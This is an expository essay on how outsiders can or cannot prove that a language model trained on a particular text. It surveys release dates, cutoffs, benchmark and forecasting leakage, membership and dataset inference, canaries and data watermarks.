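Suppose an engineer began writing a report on March 9, 2026, and her company wants to know whether gpt-oss-120b trained on it. OpenAI released the weights on August 5, 2025. The company computes the hash of its copy and compares it with one recorded by somebody else that August. If the two match, the weights were final seven months before she began the report. The company doesn't need to rely on OpenAI's declared cutoff or its records. It still has to check that the hash really dates from August and that the software its staff use runs this file and not a fine-tuned version.

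If the engineer had written the report in March 2025, the same file would not show whether the model had trained on it, because the report would be older than the release. The company would then have to rely on the declared cutoff of July 2024 and assume that it covers every stage of training.

When a model is available only online, it is hard to know which weights produced an answer. Suppose an author published a story on April 14, 2025, and wants to show that it was not in the training data of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, a Google model whose name includes the date March 25. If that version answered her questions, the story was published about three weeks too late to be in its training data. But in the Google forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a developer reports requesting this version and getting a response labeled as the May 6 version. In a second thread, *Has version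 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a reply says that Google has redirected requests for the May 6 version to gemini-2.5-pro. The story predates the May version, so if that version answered her, she has only Google's declared training cutoff to rely on.

Paleka and colleagues write that most providers do not change the weights of a version after releasing it. The forum reports are consistent with this, since Google could have kept the March weights intact and sent requests to a different model. The author would be misled either way. She can reduce the risk by saving the full response to each request, because the model label in it may differ from the name she requested.

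She could also monitor the service for changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token and checks whether the average log probabilities have shifted. It can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as existing methods, which are so expensive that most updates go unmonitored. But it needs token probabilities, which many closed frontier models no longer return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) studies the same problem for a user with no special access.

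Both kinds of monitoring have to begin before the data exists, because they cannot reveal earlier changes. A detected change also does not show that the model was trained on new data. The provider may have compressed the weights to save money or edited the system prompt (the standing instructions it places before every conversation).

### Misdated pages and live search

Dating the data can be as hard as dating the model. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for pages from before the opening date of each of 393 forecasting questions. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions. About a third of the pages from each search engine contained information from after the cutoff date. One was a missile database that first appeared in 2017 and listed launches up to 2023. Another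 was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.

These errors make new text look old, which is fairly harmless in a date argument because the auditor only misses a chance to prove absence. Errors that make old text look new are much worse. If a newspaper reprints a 2019 article with a 2026 date, an auditor who trusts that date will wrongly conclude that a 2025 model cannot have seen the article. An archived copy from 2019 would expose the mistake, so an auditor should search for older copies before relying on a date.

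Text that a model receives at run time, such as a search result or recent facts in the system prompt, can make a sound date argument look wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system prompt for Anthropic's Claude app mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024. A user who asked about the inauguration and got the right answer could easily have concluded that the stated cutoff was false.

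### Declared and effective cutoffs

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues made the best-known early attempt to check cutoffs against models' behavior. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well each model predicted each version. They defined a model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia as the month whose versions it predicted best.

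Models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, did best on Wikipedia versions from that month. The RedPajama models did best on versions from 2019, although their training data included a full copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues had access to the data and found that this was because more than 80 percent of its Wikipedia documents were older versions from general web crawls. New crawls contain much old text, and deduplication software often misses copies with small differences.

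An effective cutoff helps someone who asks a model about current tax law, but it is the wrong date for proving absence because the corpus can contain later text. Cheng and colleagues also found Wikipedia text in RefinedWeb, the dataset used to train the Falcon models, even though its makers had removed every page from wikipedia.org. The text came from other websites that had copied it. A developer's statement that it excluded a site therefore doesn't establish that the site's text is absent.

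Cheng and colleagues needed token probabilities, but Pęzik and colleagues needed only answers, so they could test closed models. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, raise a problem for any test based on what a model knows, which is that a model can score above chance on outcomes it never saw. They gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth that quarter was above or below 2 percent. For comparison, they used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with a version for each year, trained only on text up to the end of that year. The 2011 version got an AUC of 0.60 on quarters from 2012 to 2024. In a similar test on whether the Federal Reserve had raised or lowered interest rates, models with no access to the outcome scored 0.79 on 31 items.

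Models whose training data could not have contained the answers can still beat chance, because some answers are more common in some periods and a model's guesses can happen to match that pattern. Beating chance on events after a model's declared cutoff therefore does not prove that it trained on later data. Arunkumar and colleagues recommend comparing the model's score with those of models that could not have trained on the answers, using the same questions. By that standard, six of the seven modern models they tested had retained some information about past growth. The same study found that membership scores differed more by a document's period and type than by whether the model had trained on it, which is a reason not to use post-cutoff texts as a control group.

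### Benchmarks newer than the model

Benchmark makers use the date argument when they write questions after a model's training has ended, and *MathArena* uses recent contests in the same way. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human results to adjust for difficulty. Many models did 10 to 20 percent better on AIME 2024 than the adjustment predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, did about 40 percent better. The difference was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous contest. The most likely explanation is that the 2024 AIME problems were in the models' training data, although developers could also have inflated the scores by choosing the model versions that did best on AIME 2024.

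The developer of a closed model could in theory update it in the short gap between a contest's publication and the test. Balunovic and colleagues ran their tests within hours or days of publication and argue that training takes much longer. Their argument is reasonable for ordinary practice but would not rule out a deliberate effort to update the model in time.

The platform has since moved from contests to research mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes monthly sets of questions taken from newly published papers. Each set is retired after three months, and the models run without internet access so that they cannot look up the source paper. The best score rose from a little under 20 percent to 80.6 percent in a year, so it is important to know whether memorization contributed.

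The content of a newly published paper may not be new, because a mathematician may have posted a draft or given a talk months before. The platform's automated checks test whether an answer could be inferred from earlier work, but they can't find a draft that circulated privately. Dekoninck and colleagues also use OpenAI models to write and check the questions, so OpenAI receives them before publication. This makes no difference to a model that was already final, but for a later OpenAI model, the date that counts is the day the question was sent to OpenAI.

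Dekoninck and colleagues report that a model's scores on question sets from before and after its release are almost always very consistent, and take this as evidence that their precautions work. The comparison is decent evidence for mathematics, where knowing about recent events seldom helps, but it can be badly misleading for questions about the news.

### Forecasting tests on past events

Researchers can test how well a model predicts the future by waiting for events to happen, but this takes months or years. Many instead use backtesting, which means asking the model about past events as if it were an earlier date. The test is fair only if the model has no information from after that date. When later information reaches the model, researchers call this temporal leakage.

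One way to show absence is to use the model's training cutoff. A common check compares the model's scores on events before and after that date, on the theory that memory helps only with the earlier ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's declared cutoff. None of the models could have remembered the answers, but four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions and so would have failed the check. Wrong cutoffs could explain this, but the gaps all collapsed when they tested the five models over the same period. The better explanation is that models know more about the world just after their cutoff than about the world a year later.

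Zhang and Stadie also prove that no amount of scoring can separate the two effects without outside information. They use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. On questions from before the cutoff, the observed score is

observed score = honest score − help from memory

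and a test reveals only the left side. If a model averages 0.15 on these questions, its honest score could be anything from 0.15 to 1, so memory could have improved its score by anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would narrow the uncertainty about the 0.15 but not about how to divide it.

Even a faint memory of an event can greatly improve a model's forecast score. Suppose that a model would have given an event a 40 percent chance without any memory of it, that the event happened, and that a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70 percent. The Brier score, which measures error, falls from 0.36 to 0.09, a reduction of three quarters. In general, moving the forecast a fraction w of the way to the truth reduces the score by a fraction w(2 − w).

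Zhang and Stadie suggest two ways to measure leakage. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, because without leakage error should rise gradually. The second is to compare the model with one that could not have seen any of the answers. They found one such jump among the leading models, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspect. The first method assumes the declared cutoff is correct, so it cannot confirm it, although Zhang and Stadie test how much their results depend on that cutoff.

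Search is the other main route by which later information reaches a model. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, at least one page revealed the answer outright for 41 percent of questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. They then had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 events from 2025, after its cutoff, for which Google had returned a page with the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with pages free of later information, and 0.108 with the pages that leaked the most. The model's weights could not contain the outcomes, so the improvement came entirely from what it read at run time. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) split the reasons behind 2,769 forecasts into separate claims, dated each one, and found substantial leakage through memory as well as search.

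A model can infer the answers to some forecasting questions from the fact that they have already been resolved. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If someone tests a model on it in 2025 and already knows the answer, that answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They estimate that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10 percent in another can be answered this way. A correct forecast on such a question is no evidence that the model trained on the outcome.

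### Models trained only on old text

Researchers have also built models that should contain no information from after a chosen year. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They describe such models as "contamination-free by construction", but theirs contains some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier, smaller version clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, which began in 1933.

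Levine and colleagues filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronisms, but it missed some. They say later facts can enter the corpus through misdated modern documents and through modern introductions or footnotes in old books. Scanned pages are another risk, because modern AI systems transcribe them more accurately than older software but sometimes insert modern facts.

All of this was possible because Levine and colleagues trained the model in the 2020s, when the later text already existed. The weights of gpt-oss-120b cannot contain a report from 2026, no matter how carelessly OpenAI handled its training data. The absence of post-1930 text from talkie, by contrast, depends on dating every document correctly in a corpus of hundreds of billions of tokens. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that readers could still tell a modern model's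 imitations of period prose from the real thing, even after fine-tuning. It calls pretraining only on books from the period "the only method guaranteed to be free of anachronism". The experience with talkie suggests that this guarantee holds only if the books are dated correctly.

Later training can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and fine-tuned talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped its behavior and report that the smaller version wrote in listicles afterward. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) avoids modern models at this stage by taking the example answers directly from historical documents. The resulting model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), on a model of classical Chinese, says that a modern model fine-tuned on old text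 has no such cutoff, because everything from its original training remains in the weights.

Chinese annals compiled after the cutoff are also an unusually good source of test material for Lüshi-1840. The annals arrange entries by the year described, so the test can compare how well the model predicts entries about events before and after 1840 in the same kind of text. As with the questions about economic growth, the test needs a control model, because later entries may be harder to predict for other reasons.

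### Data older than the cutoff

If data is older than a model's cutoff, its date can't establish whether the model saw it. For example, the Federal Reserve's policy statements are public, widely copied and precisely dated. Arunkumar and colleagues searched for their wording in the published corpus of OLMo-2. The latest statement they found dates from November 2, 2022, although more were published before the cutoff listed on the model's information page, about a year later. The search counted only exact matches, so it may have missed altered copies.

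## Why a model's outputs seldom show that it was trained on a text

For a text older than the model, an outsider without the training record has to test the model itself, usually by membership inference. Reza Shokri and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and early work applied it mostly to models trained on small, labeled datasets. Membership inference is much harder with language models, because they train on trillions of tokens and process most texts only once or a few times.

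All such tests rely on the fact that training a model on a text lowers the model's loss on that text. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that flagging every text with a loss below a threshold produces many false positives, because predictable text has a low loss even if it never appeared in the training data.

Later tests are meant to adjust for how easy a text is to predict without having trained on it. One compares the model's loss with the size of the text after compression by zlib, a common compression program. Another, Min-K%, averages the loss over only the least probable tokens, which leaves out words that any model would predict. Neighborhood tests compare the model's loss on a text with its loss on slightly altered copies. Reference tests compare the model's loss with that of a second model that did not train on the text. Nearly all of these tests need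 token probabilities.

### How faint the trace is

A model has little room to store individual texts. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the capacity of small language models by training them on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so the models could only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. The paper cites a modern model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. If that model had the same capacity per parameter and divided it evenly across its training data, it could store about 0.002 bits per token, or 2 bits for a 1,000-token article, which is as much information as the results of two coin tosses.

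Real models don't divide their capacity evenly among their training texts. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorization grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data and the length of the prompt. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern models have trained on too much data for membership inference to be reliable on an average text.

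Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, directly measured the trace that training leaves. They repeated the 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI. Because the institute publishes its training data and the order in which it is used, they could keep the same text in the same order while replacing about 0.2 percent of it with their own documents. They drew these from 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document from each pair to insert. For comparison, they used the institute's released model, which had not been trained on the inserted documents.

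For documents the model had never seen, one exposure lowered the loss by an average of 0.022 nats per token, after subtracting the change in loss on the paired document left out of training. This makes a typical token about 2 percent more probable. The famous lines and the plain modern sentences in Nik Khah's study differed by 1.67 nats, about 75 times as much, so ordinary differences between texts easily hide the effect of training on one of them.

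Training on similar texts can also lower a model's loss on a text more than training on the text itself. Banaei and colleagues found that the loss on scientific papers they never inserted into the training data fell by 0.042 nats per token, because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a particular paper lowered its loss by only a further 0.023. If the loss on a scientist's paper falls between two versions of a model, the cause could therefore be training on other scientists' papers.

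The trace also fades as training continues. Documents added during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps kept at most 21 percent of their peak effect by the end of mid-training. But post-training weakened the trace only slightly, and 89 percent of the average effect remained after the institute's full recipe for turning the model into an assistant.

### What the best tests detect

Duan, Suri and colleagues ran the main tests on models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile (*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, 2024). In most settings, the tests barely beat random guessing. The researchers attributed this to the large amount of training data, the small number of passes through it, and how much wording texts outside the corpus can share with texts inside it. In a review the same year, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues argued that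 when tests did seem to work, much of their success came from how researchers had assembled the evaluation texts.

This left open whether better tests would succeed. The strongest known methods train many extra models for comparison, which is normally far too expensive for language models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models, the largest with about a billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a pool of web text, so for any text in the pool, they could compare the losses of models that had trained on it with the losses of models that had not, and see which group the model under test resembled more. They used 128 comparison models for each test.

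When the models passed through their data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on the size of the model, and was 0.553 for the largest. For a model with 140 million parameters, repetition raised the AUC from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Even among the 1,000 texts that scored as most likely to be members, 287 were non-members, compared with about 500 expected from random guessing.

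Banaei and colleagues had an even better comparison, a twin model that differed from the tested one in almost nothing but the inserted documents. Their main test reached an AUC of 0.767. But with one threshold for all kinds of text, it caught only 3.8 percent of members at a false positive rate of 1 percent. An auditor who began with even odds that a text was in the training data would put the probability at about 79 percent if the test flagged the text and 49 percent if it didn't. The best variant, which set a separate threshold for each kind of text, caught 31.4 percent. Tests without a comparison model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance when the kinds of text were pooled.

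The broadest recent trial is Shi, Xiang and colleagues' *OLMO-DETECT* (2026), which covers nine kinds of data from all the main stages of training OLMo 2. For each kind, they matched members and non-members in wording and, where possible, in quality and date. They then rejected any non-member that shared 20 percent or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. As a last check, they had a simple program guess membership from the words alone. It scored within 0.02 of chance on every kind of data, so the texts themselves gave little indication of membership.

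Of the 18 tests tried, three learn from labeled examples. The best of each type had an average AUC of 0.68, and the 15 others averaged 0.58. The best test that needed no labels was the zlib comparison, one of the oldest and simplest. Larger models were somewhat easier to test, but the average AUC rose only from 0.56 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.60 at 13 billion and 0.61 at 32 billion.

The one exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems written for training and testing models, on which the zlib test reached 0.99 for the largest model. Repetition in the corpus does not explain this well. Members from the general web text appeared about nine times each, but the better tests averaged only 0.62 on them, while a set of worked math solutions scored 0.74 even though its members appeared only 1.5 times each. A benchmark maker with neat, uniform problems may therefore have much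 better evidence than a novelist or a newspaper. A developer could also disguise a text before training on it, which would weaken any test that depends on the text's wording.

### The false positive rate that outsiders cannot measure

Someone who accuses a developer of using a text has to show that the test would probably have come out differently if the developer had not used it. Zhang and colleagues build their case against membership inference on this requirement. Suppose that a developer collected a corpus containing a text x and removed x before training. Call the remaining corpus D₀. The false positive rate for x is then

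FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S], where f is a model trained on D₀

Here T(f, x) is the test's score for the text, and S is the set of scores that the auditor treats as a flag. The probability is over the randomness in training, such as the order of the data, with the text held fixed. To measure the rate, an auditor would train many models on D₀ and calculate the fraction that the test flags.

Hayes and colleagues could do this because they trained every model themselves. An outsider auditing a closed commercial model doesn't know what is in D₀ or exactly how the developer trained on it, and could not afford the training runs anyway. The outsider has only one finished model, which may or may not have been trained on the text.

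Auditors therefore usually keep the one model they have, run the test on many other texts that were certainly absent from training, and report how often it flags them. Zhang and colleagues show with a simple example that this rate can be misleading. Suppose a model not trained on x has a loss on x of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, depending on luck in training, while its loss on every other absent text is always 1. The auditor flags any text with a loss below 0.5. The true false positive rate for x is then 1/2, but the auditor will estimate it as 0, because the test will never flag any of the other absent texts, even if the auditor tries a million of them.

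Luck in training affects real models too, though none behaves quite like this. Hayes and colleagues found that many of their predictions about individual texts could flip when they changed only the random order of the data. For many texts in the training data, the chance of a correct identification was close to one half. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a low average error rate guarantees nothing about a particular text, and tries instead to limit the share of wrong identifications in a whole set.

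The argument is weaker for models with a public training recipe. Banaei and colleagues also used a comparison model that the Allen Institute had trained on the same data in a different order, and it kept 92 percent of the twin's advantage over chance. An outsider with enough computing power could train such a model, but the recipe would have to include the training data, and anyone who has the data can search it for the text. The argument still applies fully to models with closed training data, where membership inference would be most useful.

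An auditor can avoid this problem, without retraining a model, by comparing x with controls that were just as likely to have been the text in question. If x is drawn at random from a group of N candidates, and the model did not train on x or anything influenced by it, then x has only a k/N chance of ranking among the k candidates that look most like training data. Canaries, the random strings that an owner plants before publication, meet the random-draw condition by design. For ordinary text, researchers have tried three kinds of control.

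### Later texts, neighboring texts and unpublished drafts

A model cannot have trained on texts written after its training cutoff, but these texts also mention newer events and people, and their topics and style differ from those of older texts. The test set WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Debeshee Das and colleagues showed in 2024 that simple programs that never consult the model could outperform the best published tests on several sets of this kind.

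Maini and colleagues demonstrated the error by replacing the supposed members in WikiMIA with Wikipedia text that the makers of the Pile had held back from training. They kept the newer articles as controls, so neither group was in the training data of Pythia, the family of open models they tested. Min-K% still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.7, labeling the older text as trained on. When they tested it on members and non-members from the same period, its AUC was near 0.5.

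An auditor can't correct for mismatched controls by marking the results down, because a mismatch can raise or lower a test's score, and without matched texts the auditor would not know which had happened. Shi and colleagues repeated their tests on seven kinds of data with members picked at random instead of matched to the non-members, and the AUC of one test moved by 0.42. On mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised the score of the plain loss test by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib test by 0.31.

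Meeus and colleagues tried to reduce the difference by choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff. They compared scientific papers from the month before and the month after the February 2023 cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open model. Simple programs could not tell the two groups apart, which is an improvement. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the method does not cover older papers, which make up nearly all of any archive. It also requires knowing the exact cutoff, and the cutoffs developers state are not that reliable.

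Even if the cutoff is correct, the newest papers are poor choices for a detection test, because the developer may have copied the archive before they appeared. Any that were included had little time to spread across the web, so the corpus probably contains few copies of them. Failing to detect them would therefore be almost no evidence that the archive was left out of training.

Unpublished drafts avoid the problem of dates. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author compare the model's behavior on a published chapter with its behavior on earlier drafts that nobody else has seen. This assumes that the published version was picked at random from the drafts, but writers usually publish the version they consider best, and polished prose may have a lower loss than rough prose even in a model trained on neither.

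Publication also creates a difference between a text and its unused drafts, because other people can quote and discuss only the published version. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Harry Potter, whose name could equally well have been Leo Osborne. To find the actual false positive rate, an auditor would have to change the name in every review, encyclopedia entry and fan page, allow for the books' influence on everything else people wrote, and train a new model on the result. This objection is much weaker for an obscure report that nobody quoted, but the auditor would still need drafts of equal quality.

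### Exposure and fame

Nik Khah, writing in September 2026, compared different models on the same sentences instead of looking for a better control text. The training corpora of OLMo-2 and Pythia are both public, so he could count the exact copies of a sentence in each. He took 747 sentences of 10 to 16 words from the middle of six classic novels. For each sentence, he compared the difference in loss between an OLMo-2 model and a Pythia model with the difference in the number of copies in their training data. If exposure leaves a trace, the model trained on more copies of a sentence should have the lower loss on it. The difficulty of the sentence largely cancels out, because both models are tested on the same words.

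He compared sentences only with others from the same book, because one model might do better on Herman Melville's prose in general for reasons unrelated to the number of copies in its training data. The rank correlation was -0.084 for the pair of models with about 7 billion parameters and -0.065 for the pair with about 13 billion. A perfect relationship would give -1. Exposure explained less than 1 percent of the variation, and the result for the larger pair could be due to chance (p = 0.067). When he compared the six books as wholes, the correlation for the smaller pair was -0.94. An auditor who ignored the differences between books could easily have mistaken that correlation for strong evidence of memorization.

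The ordinary loss test had an AUC of 0.60 on sentences from the novels, and this did not improve with more copies. The AUC was 0.66 for sentences with 1 to 9 copies, 0.59 for those with 10 to 99, and 0.57 for those with 100 to 999. Only the famous lines, which had a median of 1,192 copies, reached 0.83.

Sentences that appear a thousand times in one corpus tend to be famous, so they are common in other corpora too. The ratio between the two corpora's counts varied about 27-fold across most of the ordinary sentences but only sixfold across the famous ones, all of which were more common in OLMo-2's corpus. Nik Khah therefore had no famous lines that were frequent in one corpus and rare in the other, and where exposure was strong enough to detect, he could not separate its effect from that of fame. The models' low loss on the famous lines might come from the copies, from the many imitations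 and allusions, or from the qualities that made people quote them.

The choice of controls also mattered. The score was 0.83 when he compared the famous lines with versions in which a word or two had changed, but 0.94 when he compared them with plain modern sentences, using the same model and the same famous lines. With only twelve lines, the margins of error are wide and overlap, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The much larger trial by Shi and colleagues makes it likely that effects of this kind are real.

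Even a one-word edit makes a biased control. In more than 90 percent of the pairs from the novels, the original sentence had a lower loss than the edited one, typically by about 0.4 nats per token. In the two smaller models, this gap was no larger for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with a handful. A test that compared each sentence with its edit would be right more than 90 percent of the time and look like an excellent detector, but it would mostly measure how well the author's own words fit.

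Detection doesn't always require a thousand copies. When Banaei and colleagues inserted scientific papers several times, they detected most of them at a 1 percent false positive rate after somewhere between four and eight exposures. But they tested whole papers, which have far more tokens than a sentence, and had a twin model for comparison. Nik Khah's setting is closer to that of an outsider with one model and one passage. Model size may also matter, since in his results the gap between originals and edits grew with the number of copies only in the 13-billion-parameter model. That finding rests on the same twelve famous lines, and he treats it as a reason to test larger models.

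### Pooling evidence from many documents

Rights holders usually care about a whole body of work, and weak evidence from many texts can add up to strong evidence about the whole. Dataset inference uses this idea and is the most promising response to the failures of membership inference on single texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference tests work on language models, but only when the auditor has several documents to combine.

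In the version by Maini and colleagues, the owner supplies a suspect set of text, which the developer may have used, and a similar set that the developer cannot have seen. The auditor splits each set in two, runs 52 membership tests on the first halves, and fits a formula that gives more weight to the tests that separate the sets best. The auditor then applies the formula to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the two sets' average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

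They tried this on Pythia with all 20 parts of the Pile, using up to 1,000 texts from each side for the final comparison. The test detected training on every part and gave no false positives when they compared two sets that were both absent from training. Far fewer texts can be enough with a close comparison model. Banaei and colleagues calculate that, for an 80 percent chance of detecting training at the 5 percent level, an auditor would need 13 matched pairs with their twin model, 14 with the model trained in a different order, and 87 with the public checkpoint from just before mid-training.

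Pooling texts reduces noise, but it cannot remove a consistent difference between the two sets. Suppose the losses of individual texts have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats and training lowers the average by 0.022. With 100 texts in each set, the standard error of the difference is 0.07 nats, about three times the effect, so the auditor probably couldn't detect it. With 10,000 in each, the standard error is 0.007, and the auditor could. But if the unseen texts are 0.022 nats harder for some unrelated reason, the larger sample makes that difference just as easy to detect, and the auditor becomes more confident in a false accusation.

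Good matches are hard to find. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 posts by a single blogger and shuffled them at random. They fine-tuned a small model on some of the posts, then used dataset inference to test whether it had also trained on others, which it had not. The test wrongly indicated training in all five of their setups, with p-values of 0.002 or less. The researchers explain that each post has its own subject and vocabulary, so two groups of posts differ even after shuffling. The test also counts 25 passages from one post as 25 independent pieces of evidence, which probably contributes to the error. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a dishonest author could deliberately supply badly matched texts to incriminate a developer.

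Their remedy is to generate the unseen set. A language model learns to imitate the author and writes new endings for real passages, which the auditor compares with the real endings. Because the imitations are never perfect, the auditor trains two classifiers to tell them from the real endings. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the audited model's membership scores. If the second does better, the scores must contain information that the text does not, and that information probably comes from training. At a threshold of p < 0.05, this method gave the right answer for both the blog and 16 parts of the Pile. But at the threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used, four of the 16 sets that the model had never seen would have counted as training data.

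*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested both methods under more realistic conditions, together with CoDeC, which checks whether showing the model one item from a dataset helps it predict another. The tests covered benchmarks and other fairly small datasets, and it was known whether each model had trained on them. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. The original form of dataset inference worked on GSM8K, but it wrongly indicated that three sizes of OLMo 2 had trained on parts of the benchmarks MMLU and DROP, probably because the test questions used as unseen data differed in difficulty or style from the questions under suspicion. The method also failed to detect a set of medical exam questions in all seven medical models that had trained on it.

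The version with artificial text needs more data than most benchmarks contain. It was right in 12 of 32 cases with 2,000 examples from each part of the Pile, and in 23 of 32 with generators trained on nearly the full data. CoDeC gave high scores both to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and to the parts it had not. Zarzecki and colleagues consider it useful for comparing many models on one dataset, but not for deciding whether a given model trained on a given part.

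An owner who plans ahead can get better evidence. A benchmark maker could write 2,000 questions, pick 1,000 at random to publish, and keep the others private, so that the two halves differ only by chance. A model could still learn from online discussions of the published questions without training on the questions themselves, so the maker would have to test soon after publication or keep the questions obscure. The owner of a novel or newspaper archive that has been online for years can no longer hold anything back.

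## When outputs do prove training

When a benchmark maker publishes a random half of her questions, chance alone determines which half a model could have trained on. A document's owner can use the same idea by planting a canary, a single randomly drawn string, and checking whether a model predicts it better than the other strings she could have drawn. If the model predicts the canary clearly better, that can prove it trained on the document, but the lack of a clear difference proves very little.

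### A number drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit identifier to each article. Call the set of possible identifiers X and the one the publisher drew x. An auditor computes the model's loss on every identifier in X, ranks them from lowest loss to highest, and flags the article if x is among the first k. The false positive rate is then at most k/|X|, where |X| is the number of possible identifiers. The proof has four steps:

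1. Suppose the model never trained on x or on anything influenced by it. The publisher's choice of x then had no effect on the model.
2. Take that model as fixed and rank the identifiers. At most k of them can be in the first k places.
3. The publisher was equally likely to draw any identifier, so the chance that x is one of those k is at most k/|X|.
4. This is true of every model that training could have produced, so it is also true on average over the luck of training.

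There are a billion nine-digit identifiers. If the auditor flags the article whenever x ranks in the first 1,000, then

FPR ≤ 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1 in a million

The auditor doesn't need to know the training corpus or retrain the model. A model may still, by chance, end up with an unusually low loss on some identifiers, but the publisher is unlikely to have drawn one of those.

Calculating a billion losses would take a lot of compute, so the auditor can compare x with a random sample of alternatives instead. A one-in-a-million result still requires a sample of about a million.

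The proof fails if the identifier can reach the corpus without the article. For example, if the publisher puts the number in the article's web address, anyone who links to the article copies the number. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiding a random string in the page's code, where only a crawler is likely to read it. The publisher also has to report every test, because testing a separate identifier in each of 1,000 articles raises the chance of at least one false flag to as much as 1 in 1,000.

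The bound limits false accusations, but the test can still miss a developer who used the article. To rank the right number in the top thousand of a billion, a model has to narrow the possibilities a millionfold, which takes about 20 bits of information. Morris and colleagues' figures imply that a model can memorize only about a tenth of that per article on average, so a canary that appears once will usually go undetected.

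### Marks repeated across many documents

Repetition solves much of this problem. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) propose putting the same random mark in every document of a collection. The auditor compares the model's loss on this mark with its loss on many other marks drawn the same way. The p-value is the share of those other marks with a lower loss.

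The experiments tested two kinds of mark on small models trained on 100 million tokens. One was a string of random characters at the end of each document. The other replaced some letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a swap that readers can't see but that changes the tokens. Marking more documents made detection easier up to about 200 documents, after which it helped little. Longer strings also helped, because their average loss varies less by chance. When several owners used lookalike letters, their marks weakened one another, but this didn't happen with random strings.

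To test the method on a large model, Wei and colleagues used BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Nobody had planted marks in its training data, so they used cryptographic hashes, which look like random strings, from posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They could reliably detect hashes that appeared more than 90 times. A newspaper could easily put a string in that many articles, but someone who publishes a single report would have to rely on other people copying it. The test also requires token probabilities, and it won't work if the developer strips out the marks when cleaning the data.

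An auditor can detect another kind of watermark from a model's replies alone. A random seed divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a language model writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model that trains on enough of this text learns the same preference. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a passage that should contain about 9 green tokens contains 28, which would happen by chance about 7 times in 100 trillion. They report that detection works when as little as 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, that would be 750 billion tokens, more than almost any owner has. The method is more useful for detecting distillation, because a company can watermark its own model's outputs and a student model may train mostly on those outputs.

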